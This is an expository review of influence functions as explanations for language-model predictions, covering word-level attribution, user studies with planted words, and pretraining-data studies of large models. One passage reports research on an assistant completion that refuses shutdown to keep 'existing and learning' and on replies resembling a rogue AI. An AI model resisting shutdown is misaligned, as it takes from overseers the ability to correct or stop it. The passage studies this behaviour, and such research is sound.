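An influence score applies to a whole training example, so it does not show which words made the example influential. For the BoolQ question "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the top-ranked training example asks "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?" and comes with a passage about kinds of basil. The two questions have the same form, both concern biology, and both compare names that share a word. A reader has to guess which of these similarities mattered, if any did. Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that a list of training examples alone leaves the reader to work this out.

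### The influence of a single word

A formula from Koh and Liang can narrow down the guess. It estimates what would happen if someone changed a training example instead of deleting it. Let $z'$ be the training example $z$ with one word replaced. The derivation moves a little weight from $z$ to $z'$, and at a weight of $1/n$ the new text has taken the old one's place. The estimated effect is the difference between two ordinary influence scores:

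$$\text{estimated change in test loss on replacing } z \text{ with } z' = \frac{I(z) - I(z')}{n}$$

The change of wording can be large, because the formula gradually shifts weight from one fixed text to another. In the invented set of 1,000 film reviews, a positive review with "unfulfilling" had a score of −34.5, and one with "film" had a score of −0.34. Replacing "unfulfilling" with "film" in the first review would lower the test loss by about 0.034, so nearly all of that review's influence comes from one word.

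Testing every word of a long review this way requires a new training gradient for each altered text. A faster method treats the change as a small shift in the embedding $e(w)$ of word $w$ and differentiates the influence score:

$$\nabla_{e(w)} I(z) = \nabla_{e(w)}\left(s_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)\right)$$

The vector $s_{\text{test}}$ is already known, so one more backward pass gives the slopes for all words of the training example. Pezeshkpour and colleagues use these slopes in one version of training-feature attribution, their combined method. They average each word's 768 slopes to get its score, then colour the words by score.

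The average is a doubtful choice because it measures the effect of raising all 768 numbers by the same amount, which does not correspond to deleting or replacing a word. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also acknowledge that the combined method has the known problems of both saliency maps and influence scores.

### Counting words over many examples

If a pattern consists of particular words, a program can look for them across many training examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried two methods. The first takes the training examples in the top and bottom 10% of the ranking, picks the highest-scoring word in each, and lists the most common of these words. The second trains a small bag-of-words classifier to distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential, and lists the words with the largest weights.

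The results depended heavily on the version of the method. On the film reviews with ratings, the 98% success rate came from counting highlighted words in influential examples. The bag-of-words classifier reached only 48% with influential examples. The highest rate, 99%, came from using that classifier with the nearest neighbours in BERT's representation, which requires no influence function. Neighbours also did better on HANS, where the top highlighted word occurred in both sentences of the training pair in 72% to 81% of cases, about twice the rate for influential pairs.

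Reversing a review's rating on the ten-point scale, so that 1 became 9, changed 34% of the predictions, while removing the rating changed only 9%. For most reviews, the rest of the text was enough to produce the same label, so a rating listed in an explanation may be something the model uses without being what determined its prediction.

In a third case, on hate speech, Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not know in advance which words they were looking for. They trained a classifier on 5,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Earlier research had found that such classifiers tend to give higher toxicity scores to posts in African-American English. When the researchers read the influential tweets, they saw a difference between the lists for correct and incorrect predictions but could not find any anomaly in the data. They then collected the top words from misclassified tweets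 and from the training tweets that influenced them, excluding words on a list of hate-speech terms. To check the results, they masked each word in the test tweets and counted how many predictions changed.

| Word or sign | Highlighted in test tweets | Highlighted in influential training tweets | Predictions changed by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "white" | No | Yes | 33.3% |
| "you" | Yes | Yes | 13.6% |
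| "the" | Yes | No | 12.7% |
| "is" | No | Yes | 12.5% |
| Full stop | Yes | No | 12.1% |
| Colon | Yes | No | 11.1% |
| @ | Yes | Yes | 10.5% |
| Exclamation mark | No | Yes | 7.6% |
| & | Yes | No | 7.1% |
| "trash" | No | Yes | 5.0% |

Masking a random word changed 1.8% of predictions on average, so the model did depend on all ten items. But the table gives little reason to prefer the combined method. Only "white" stands out, and it forms an insult with "trash", so the model's use of it may have been legitimate. The other three items that only the combined method found changed 8.4% of predictions on average, compared with 10.8% for the four that only ordinary highlighting found.

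For BoolQ, Pezeshkpour and colleagues supplemented their reading with the bag-of-words classifier. For half of the test questions that contained "same", that word was among the ten most strongly associated with influence. Their rewording checks had shown that the model often kept its answer when "the same as" became "different from". This is a fault in the model, but the edits don't show that the training questions on the list caused it. A model that largely ignored the question and answered from the passage would fail in the same way. Rewording the influential training questions and retraining would be a more direct check.

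### Linking a word in the input to words in the training data

Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Pair the Dots*, ask which parts of which training examples made the model attend to a particular word of the test input. They first score each word by adding up the slopes of the label's probability with respect to the word's embedding. This saliency score $s(t)$ depends on the model's parameters, so an influence function can target it in place of the test loss:

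$$I_t(z) = -\nabla_\theta s(t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive $I_t(z)$ means that giving training example $z$ more weight would raise the saliency of word $t$. Meng and colleagues find the responsible word in $z$ by replacing each word with an unknown-word marker and measuring how much $I_t(z)$ falls.

One of their test sentences, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, begins "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" and goes on to recommend low expectations. The model wrongly labelled it positive, and "best" was the most salient word. Four of the top five training examples also contain "best", including "another best of the year selection". Meng and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned to distinguish the praise in "best of the year" from the neutral "best way". This explanation is much easier to follow than a list of five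 film reviews without highlights. But Meng and colleagues did not compare their method with a word search, and searching for positive reviews containing "best" would have found similar examples.

They tested the links by altering the training data. For each test review from IMDB, a collection of film reviews, they replaced a word in one training review with a synonym, choosing a change that should make the model attend less to the salient word. After retraining on the altered reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 68.1%. The fall is large, but so was the intervention, because IMDB has 25,000 reviews each for training and testing, and one change per test review could alter much of the training set. Without a comparison with random synonyms, the result is weak evidence for the links as a group and even weaker evidence for the link between any two words.

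### Nine students and the planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people can use these explanations. They planted words in IMDB film reviews so that the words predicted the label in the training data, then asked nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning to find them. There were three kinds of artefact:

- *Adjectives*: they inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", into positive reviews.
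- *First names*: they replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common names, such as Jacob or Emma.
- *Pronouns*: they kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and used forms of "they" elsewhere.

In the test set, the planted words no longer predicted the label, so a model that relied on them would make mistakes. Each student did three tasks, each with a different kind of artefact and a different kind of explanation, paired at random. In each task, the student saw ten misclassified reviews with their explanations, named the most likely artefacts, and said which label went with them. Students could also enter their own texts and see the model's predictions.

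| Explanation | Artefacts found | Matched to the right label | Texts tried on the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Words highlighted in the test review | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Words highlighted in influential training examples | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

With influential examples alone, the nine students found an average of 3.7% of the planted words, which is what would result if one student found a third of them and the other eight found none. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that most students gave up early with this explanation. They seem to have given up on testing ideas rather than on reading, since they spent nearly as long as they did with highlighted test reviews but tried less than a third as many texts.

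The advantage of the combined method over ordinary highlighting is much less certain. If the students' results had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the 15.4-point difference would be less than one standard error. With so few participants, the random pairing could also have given one explanation more of the easier artefacts.

The task favoured highlighting because all the artefacts were single words, which highlighting can point to directly. The students also knew that they were looking for words whose presence or absence went with a label. A relation such as word overlap might have reversed the ranking of the methods, as happened when Pezeshkpour and colleagues inspected the explanations themselves. No group could query the model without seeing an explanation, so part of the success may have come from trying out words. The study is good evidence that unmarked influential reviews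 are hard to use for finding a planted word, but little can be inferred from it about other patterns.

### Better judgements and better decisions

A larger study suggests why a few examples may not be enough. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) asked 300 people to explain why a classifier of Amazon reviews linked certain words to an unexpected sentiment. "Problems" predicts a positive review because satisfied customers write things like "no more problems", and "fit" predicts a negative one because people mostly mention fit when a product doesn't fit. Each participant judged four such words using one of six sets of aids.

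Without any aid, participants chose the right sentiment half the time, no better than guessing. Showing them 25 positive and 25 negative training reviews that contained the word did not significantly improve this. They did significantly better with a pie chart showing how many reviews with the word were positive and how many were negative. But people who saw only the chart struggled to describe situations in which a reviewer would use the word that way, while those who saw only the reviews did this significantly better than people without any aid. Participants made the best judgements when they had the chart and either the reviews or short phrases from them.

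The result for the reviews was weak partly because the study used equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, which hid the imbalance that the classifier had learned. An influence list need not be balanced, but its top few entries do not show how common a pattern is in the training data, and the study suggests that people need that information too. Qu and colleagues chose the reviews at random, so the study does not test whether influence scores would have selected more helpful ones.

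Examples can also improve decisions. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 26 people think aloud while they predicted incomes from tables of personal data and classified short biographies. Scores for the input features did not improve their decisions and led them to accept more of the model's mistakes. Showing two similar training examples, with their true labels and the model's predictions, reduced that overreliance. With the examples, people did better than people alone or the model alone.

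These examples came from a similarity search, and they were useful partly as a warning. If the model is wrong about a similar case, it may be wrong about this one too. A person can use that warning without learning what caused the prediction. Most of the participants also had experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples were worse than feature scores at helping people rely on the model appropriately.

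Explanations have a poor record of improving decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help. About half of the studies provided explanations, and these did not significantly improve the decisions. Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfectly rational person who knows how the inputs relate to the right answers gains nothing from an explanation computed from the input and the prediction. Such an explanation can only make existing information easier to use. Real people do not know all those relations, so labelled training examples may teach them something new about the task. This could be why examples sometimes help with decisions, but learning about the task is different from understanding the model.

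### What to show, and how much

Developers seem to want more than one or two examples. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in areas such as health and recruitment. None had heard of methods that trace predictions to training data. Developers were interested in these methods because faulty data caused many of their problems, but people who only used the systems generally did not care about training data. One developer suggested combining these methods with feature scores.

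In a follow-up survey, 31 developers investigated errors in a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model, and chose how many training examples to see. They never chose one or two, and in 64% of cases they chose ten, the maximum, so some might have wanted more. They said that a group of examples gives a better overview and lets them check a hypothesis about the error. The survey recorded what they preferred but didn't measure what they learned, and neither task involved text.

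*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) is meant to make such groups easier to interpret. It sorts influential training examples by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the same label as the test input, then selects examples that resemble the test input but differ from one another. In one case, a spam filter had flagged a joke about old ladies with tattoos. The supporting examples included other humorous observations labelled as spam, and the opposing ones were personal messages labelled as legitimate. A reader can infer from this contrast that jokes were labelled as spam in the training data, which would be harder to see from the supporting examples alone.

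Nematov and colleagues also planted labelling rules in the spam data. For one rule, they added 110 French messages and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate. When they explained predictions for French messages, 99% of the supporting examples that AIDE selected followed the rule, compared with 93% for plain influence and 59% for normalised influence. They attribute the 59% to the high loss of these training examples, which normalisation ranks lower. Normalisation helped to expose word overlap, but it can therefore also hide a pattern that is labelled inconsistently in the training data.

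When 33 volunteers rated AIDE's explanations of image classifications, most said the explanations helped. For a wrong prediction, 88% of those with more machine learning experience agreed, and 67% of those with less. The volunteers saw no other method for comparison and did not have to show that they understood the model. People often overestimate how well they understand a complex system, as Nematov and colleagues mention, so these ratings are weak evidence of whether the explanations worked.

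The highest-ranked training examples may be a poor choice when only a few can be shown. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, fine-tuned three language models of up to about 1 billion parameters on instructions and compared ways of choosing 1 to 25 training examples to explain an output. They measured how closely a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients reproduced the gradient of the test input. By this measure, common methods such as taking the highest-ranked examples often did worse than random selection. They propose choosing examples that together represent the 100 most influential ones, which avoids showing several near-duplicates.

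The comparison with random selection is less damaging than it seems. The weights in the average cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the measure penalises large gradients even when they point in the right direction. If the only chosen example had a gradient in the same direction as the test input's but three times as long, the squared error would be four times as large as with no examples at all. However, Schoenegger and Roth found that their measure correlates with how much an extra training step on the chosen examples supports the original output. They leave the question of whether people learn more from the examples it favours to future user studies.

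## What do influential examples look like for large language models?

Each training example on a classifier's influence list has a label that the reader can compare with the prediction, but generative models learn mainly from unlabelled text. For these models, the test input is a prompt with a completion, and the training examples are passages from web pages, books and code. The passages often have a fixed length (512 tokens in the first two large studies), so a passage can begin mid-sentence or join the end of one article to the start of another. A single phrase may account for most of a passage's influence score.

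Researchers usually score only a sample of these passages, although Chang and colleagues searched an entire corpus of 160 billion tokens. Sampling does the most harm to explanations that depend on rare passages. If 500 passages in the corpus state a certain fact, a sample of one passage in a thousand has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The list can then show only the highest-scoring of the other passages. A stylistic habit that occurs in millions of passages would still be well represented in the sample.

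### Shared words and shared themes

Grosse and colleagues carried out the first study at this scale in 2023, using EK-FAC on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The completions they studied included simple facts, code, sums and replies from an AI assistant. The table gives one high-ranking passage per model for four of these completions.

| Completion | Passage for the smallest model | Passage for the largest model |
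|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses to be shut down because it wants to "continue existing and learning" | A news article about a government with "no right to continue existing" | A science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks why its crew cannot stay |
| The assistant rejects a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness as "a race to the bottom" | An argument about parody that contains the same phrase | An article on designing safe objectives for AI agents |
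| The solution to a sum about selling clips | A court document about the clips that secure a lift | A worked calculation of average numbers of friends |
| A joke answer that names Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister and mentions the band Nickelback | A post about Nickelback | A satirical article about Brexit |

When the reply was a refusal to be shut down, the smallest model's top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with it but had little or no connection to its meaning. But when the completion stated a simple fact, that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, passages containing that information ranked high at every model size.

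The contrast between small and large models depends partly on which passages Grosse and colleagues chose to show. They usually skipped passages in which a few tokens carried nearly all the influence, because these often looked irrelevant. If $a$ is the list of influence scores for a passage's tokens, the rule excludes the passage when

$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert_2}{\lVert a\rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|} > \frac{2}{3}$$

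When $k$ tokens share the influence equally, this ratio is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two tokens and 0.58 for three. The rule therefore removes passages whose influence comes mainly from one or two tokens. Grosse and colleagues do not know whether such scores are errors or real influence. In a few cases they also skipped higher-ranked passages to show a more interesting one. Paid readers reviewed the top passages for seven completions and found most of the passages relevant, but their judgments measure how plausible the lists are, not how faithful.

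A test with translations depends less on judgement. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English passages with the highest influence scores for each of two completions, translated the prompts and completions into Korean and Turkish, and recomputed the scores. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated completions. Their influence grew with model size, which shared words can hardly explain. Two completions are weak evidence for a general claim, but the result fits the pattern in the table.

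Individual passages had little influence in the largest model. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, the Nickelback post scored 2.57 in the smallest model, so one more copy of it would make the joke answer about 13 times as probable. The Brexit satire scored 0.096 in the largest model, which corresponds to a 10% rise in probability. Across the eight completions plotted for that model, no passage scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the completion. Most of what these models wrote therefore seems to come from very many passages, so any ten of them are only a small selection.

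Famous quotations were the clearest exception, since the top 100 passages all contained nearly the same text as the completion. But the highest score for the opening of *Anna Karenina* was only 0.009, probably because the model had already almost memorised the sentence. The completion's gradient would then be close to zero, like that of a memorised training text.

Grosse and colleagues also used the lists to investigate why an assistant would talk like a rogue AI. In the largest model, the top passages for such replies were mostly science fiction or articles about the dangers of AI, and none concerned complex plans. They conclude that the assistant was probably imitating such texts rather than making its own plan. However, an influence list is poor evidence against any cause that is spread over many training passages. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability to plan might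 come from so many passages that none would reach the top.

### The order of words in a passage

For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", the most influential passages nearly always mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues tested this pattern with sentences about the fictional Zorald Pfaff, first president of the Republic of Astrobia. They computed each sentence's influence on the completion "Zorald Pfaff" without training the model on any of them.

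Rewording the sentence barely changed its influence score as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the score fell sharply. Deleting the office from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining score came from the name alone. Order had the same effect in translation. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin completion. With each pair reversed, the passage scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

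Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer's lower layers represent the preceding words, while its upper layers predict the next one. Training on "George Washington was the first President" would then change how the lower layers represent the name, whereas producing the name in the test completion depends on the upper layers. The gradients for the training sentence and the test completion would therefore have little in common.

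An influence list can therefore omit a sentence that a reader would consider a good source for the fact. The omission is correct if the model learned nothing about the completion from the reversed sentence. But the scores describe only small changes to the finished model, and Grosse and colleagues caution that training may connect the two orders in ways the scores do not capture.

### Facts and procedures

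In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare factual recall with reasoning. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical tasks were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line for both.

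The mathematical answers included all the working, so they were usually longer than the factual ones. To compare the two kinds of answer, Ruis and colleagues divided each influence score by the answer's information content, the negative logarithm of its probability. For example, a score of 0.2 for an answer with an information content of 20 becomes 0.01.

The 500 most influential passages contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. Individual passages usually had less influence on the mathematical answers, relative to the answers' information content.

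A passage that influenced one mathematical answer tended to influence other answers in the same task. This held for three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for factual questions. For most slope questions, several of the top 100 passages showed how to calculate a slope in code or formulas. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many texts instead of retrieving answers.

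The slope passages are good evidence for that conclusion. The correlations are weaker evidence, because answers within a task also share a layout and phrases such as "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". A passage that makes those phrases more likely would influence every answer in the task, whether or not the model learned any arithmetic from it.

The drop from 55% to 30% is also hard to interpret. It seems to show that larger models depend less on passages that state a fact, whereas Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew. The two Command R models shared only 16 of their 40 factual questions, so the different questions may account for the drop.

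In a separate check, Ruis and colleagues removed high-scoring examples from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random examples or those with the most similar gradients. This result supports the scores for groups of fine-tuning examples, but it may not hold for pretraining.

### Training with and without a pattern

A passage may rank high because of a feature that merely accompanies the one a reader notices. Sindlinger and colleagues object that earlier studies of pretraining data, including those by Chang and Ruis and their colleagues, did not rule this out. Their own test, from November 2026, uses patterns whose source in the training data they could control. It has three steps:

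1. Find every training sentence that contains a certain grammatical construction or fact.
2. Train one model on all the text and another without those sentences. Keep the test cases that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Rank the training sentences by their influence in the first model, and count how many of the top ten contain the construction or fact.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of freely usable text. For test cases about facts, they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each test case pairs a correct sentence with one or more incorrect ones that differ from it in a single detail. The model gets the case right if it gives the correct sentence the highest probability.

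### The contrast between a correct and an incorrect sentence

These pairs also make it possible to focus the score on the detail being tested. "Paris is in France" has many features that have nothing to do with the fact, such as the word "Paris", the present tense and the form of a short statement. Training sentences can have high scores for any of them. "Paris is in Germany" has the same features, so Sindlinger and colleagues subtract one score from the other:

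$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

Here $s^+$ is the correct sentence and $s^-$ the incorrect one. Some invented scores show the effect.

| Training sentence | Score for "Paris is in France" | Score for "Paris is in Germany" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in bloom." | 0.35 | 0.34 | +0.01 |
| "She left Paris to tour the rest of France." | 0.30 | 0.12 | +0.18 |
| "France won the match." | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
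| "Germany won the match." | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

"Paris is in bloom" ranks first for the correct sentence but drops to third without the shared influence. "France won the match" still ranks high, even though it doesn't mention Paris, because it makes "France" more likely in general.

The subtraction removes shared influence completely only for unnormalised scores. Sindlinger and colleagues use normalised influence, which divides by the length of each test gradient. Suppose two test gradients share a component of 3 but have lengths of 5 and 6. That component contributes 0.6 to one score and 0.5 to the other, so subtracting them leaves 0.1.

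The contrast also requires a suitable alternative. The contrast was essential for two of the four constructions, negative polarity items and reflexive pronouns, but ranking by the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results for the other two constructions and for facts. Someone explaining a model's answer does not need to know whether it is correct, because they can compare it with any answer they might have expected. The scores then explain why the model preferred one to the other.

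### How much of the removed text the scores recovered

The table shows the best result with the contrast among three influence methods (K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity). Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation.

| Pattern | Correct and incorrect version | Share of the top ten with the pattern | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
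| Questions (wh-islands) | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is in Germany" | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Lower |

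BM25 scores perfectly on reflexive pronouns because of how the test works. The two sentences differ only in the pronoun, so contrasting their word matches finds sentences with "himself", which contain the construction by definition. For facts, the same contrast leaves only the word "France", so BM25 cannot distinguish a sentence about Paris and France from one about France alone.

All the influence results for facts are far above chance. If 100 sentences mention both Paris and France, ten sentences chosen at random from 5 million would almost never include one of them. But on average, seven or eight of every ten sentences from the Wikipedia model do not connect the two entities.

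With K-FAC, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model named only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. Others contained the relation with a different answer, such as "capital of" with Germany, or with no entity. For grammar, many of the sentences that lacked the construction were still related to it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct.

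The figures for facts may understate how well the scores work. To remove a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences that named both entities, and also those that named just one if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. But they counted only sentences with both entities as hits, even though some single-entity sentences were also part of the text whose removal made the model forget.

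It is also less certain that the model had learned the facts from the removed sentences. The Wikipedia model got about 660 facts right, out of the 3,221 that its training data supported well enough to test. A second model, trained without the relevant sentences, got 261 of those 660 wrong and the other 60% right. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 103 facts, so the second model must have got about 158 facts right that the first got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain such gains by competition between answers. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw can make the model more likely to answer "Prague" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also processed their training data in different orders. If these effects can produce 158 gains, they may also have caused many of the 261 losses. In those cases, leaving the removed sentences off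 the list would not be a mistake.

The grammatical results are better supported, because removing the construction lowered the larger models' accuracy to chance or below for three of the four constructions. The exception was "there" with a quantifier, which had the best score. K-FAC did best on all four constructions and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and all their models are small by 2026 standards.

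### Indirect evidence for grammar

Influential sentences without the target pattern might be errors of the method, or they might have helped the model learn the pattern indirectly. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues tested the second possibility by retraining. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and examined 15 grammatical phenomena.

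Their score measures influence on a loss that contrasts the two sentences in a pair. If $m$ is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its gradient is the gradient of $m$ multiplied by $-\sigma(-m)$. Influence shared by both sentences therefore cancels before any normalisation. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ also gives more weight to pairs where the model favours the correct sentence less. This weight is about 0.007 at $m = 5$ and 0.5 at $m = 0$, where the two sentences are equally probable, and it approaches 1 when the model clearly favours the incorrect sentence.

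For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues ranked all the training sentences by normalised EK-FAC score and used hand-written rules to discard those that contained the phenomenon itself. They called the top 60,000 remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, indirect evidence for the phenomenon. They then retrained models without these sentences and tested them on pairs not used for the ranking.

For every phenomenon in all five models, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that BM25 had chosen for their shared vocabulary lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another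 phenomenon's evidence lowered it by 0.3.

Most of these sentences shared some structure with the phenomenon they supported. One of Dai and colleagues' test pairs asks whether "patients who can sell some couch" should be followed by "themselves" or "itself". The indirect evidence for it includes "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun and a subject but lacks the relative clause ("who can sell some couch"). In the 11 phenomena where they could measure this, the indirect evidence met the structural conditions of their rules 1.3 to 62 times as often as random sentences did, but it shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than random sentences did.

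This is the best evidence so far that influence scores from pretraining can find useful text that a word search would miss. It makes Sindlinger and colleagues' lower figures look less like failures, since at most 34% of the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences contained the phenomenon. But like Han and colleagues' removal test, this one covers only a large group, so it doesn't show whether the ten highest-ranked sentences are useful. The largest drops also tended to come from phenomena that the models had barely learned. Before any removal, their accuracy was 55% on one of these and 31% on another. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from changes in which wording the models prefer in the test sentences.

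### Scoring a concept inside the model

The loss on a completion depends on everything in it, including its topic, tone and grammar. If an assistant gives reckless medical advice, the most influential training passages may be about medicine without being reckless. Contrasting the advice with a careful answer could isolate the recklessness, but only if someone can write one that is otherwise identical.

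*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss with the activity of a concept inside the model. A concept here is a direction $v$ in the model's internal representation, a long list of numbers. Researchers can find such a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a trait from the representation. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

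If $h(x, \theta)$ is the representation of the test input $x$, the product $v \cdot h$ measures how active the concept is. An influence function can target this product in place of the loss, just as Meng and colleagues targeted the saliency of a word:

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot h(x,\hat\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive score means that giving passage $z$ more weight would make the concept more active.

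Sindlinger and colleagues report that scores based on the loss select passages that match generic concepts in the test input, while scores based on the concept lead more directly to the trait in question. Concept-based scores can mislead if the chosen direction represents something other than the intended concept. For example, a probe for reckless advice may respond to informal language that often accompanies it, and the list would then consist of informal passages. These scores also measure only a passage's effect on the concept. A passage can make a concept more active without changing a word of the output, so another experiment must show that the concept affects what the model writes.

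### Averaging over kinds of text

Another response to noisy lists is to average influence scores over whole regions of a training corpus instead of ranking single passages. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* for OLMo3-7B, whose developers have published its training data. They sorted web documents by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 bins, such as social life in question-and-answer forums. They then used TrackStar to compute the influence of up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.7 million in all.

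For a benchmark with questions $Q$ and a bin with documents $D_k$, the bin's score is the average over all pairs:

$$\bar{s}_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|\,|Q|}\sum_{j\in D_k}\sum_{q\in Q} s(j,q)$$

Averaging helps because random errors cancel. Suppose that documents in one bin support a skill by only 0.03 standard deviations of the individual scores. That is too small to detect in a single score, but the average of 10,000 independent scores has a standard error of 0.01 in the same units. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, so if normalisation favours short texts, it will raise the average of every bin that consists of short texts.

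Matlin and colleagues compared four benchmarks, one each for social reasoning, scientific reasoning, knowledge of social science, and knowledge of science and technology. The parts of the corpus that supported the two reasoning benchmarks were clearly different, and they differed more than the parts that supported the two knowledge benchmarks. Literature, for example, was among the topics that supported social reasoning.

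The map has gaps for scientific reasoning because Matlin and colleagues used categories made for web pages and left specialised collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia unsorted. This matters because Ruis and colleagues had found that code was heavily overrepresented among the most influential passages for mathematical questions. Matlin and colleagues also sampled equally from every bin, so a score describes the typical document in a bin, and a rare kind of text can have a high average score but have contributed little to the model overall. Because the scores are averaged over a whole benchmark, they explain a skill rather than any particular answer.

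To check the map without repeating the pretraining, Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it loses what it learned from chosen texts. Unlearning the high-scoring topics lowered performance on the matching benchmark more than unlearning random documents from the same bins. The researchers describe this result as partial validation.

Making a model unlearn a text is an imperfect substitute for training it without that text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that suppressed behaviour can return when a model trains on independent facts, which suggests that unlearning may hide an ability without removing it. Unlearning can also damage knowledge of related subjects. If making a model unlearn literature damages its general understanding of stories about people, its social reasoning score will fall even if it learned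 that skill from other text.

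## Is a list of influential training examples an explanation?

A list of influential training examples might not explain a prediction, even if every influence score were exact. The list would show which training examples the model's answer is most sensitive to, but someone asking why the model gave that answer may want to know something else.

### What a list adds to highlighted words

Han and colleagues argue that a saliency map may show which words affected a model's prediction, but not why. An influence list suggests which training examples led the model to respond to those words.

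Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, raise basic questions such as whether the training data supports a prediction well or the prediction was just random, and which parts of the data made it better or worse. Readers cannot answer these questions from a saliency map, because it does not show how the training data shaped the model.

A list can also point to a pattern that no single word carries, as the high-overlap pairs did for HANS. Developers can act on the list too. They can't edit what users type, but they can correct a training label, remove a text or add counterexamples. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) starts from the problem that training sets have grown too large to check by hand, so they contain outliers and wrong labels.

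The advantage of influence lists in leading developers to the training data is smaller than it looks. A developer can also search the training set for a highlighted word. And deleting the examples on an influence list may leave the prediction unchanged, even if the influence scores are accurate.

### A cause in training without the computation

Training examples shape a model's parameters, and the parameters then turn an input into an output. An influence list covers only the first step. For the same input, two classifiers could have similar lists of training pairs that share many words, even if one classifier only counts shared words and the other also compares their order. Han and colleagues concede that influence functions don't directly show which interactions between words the model used.

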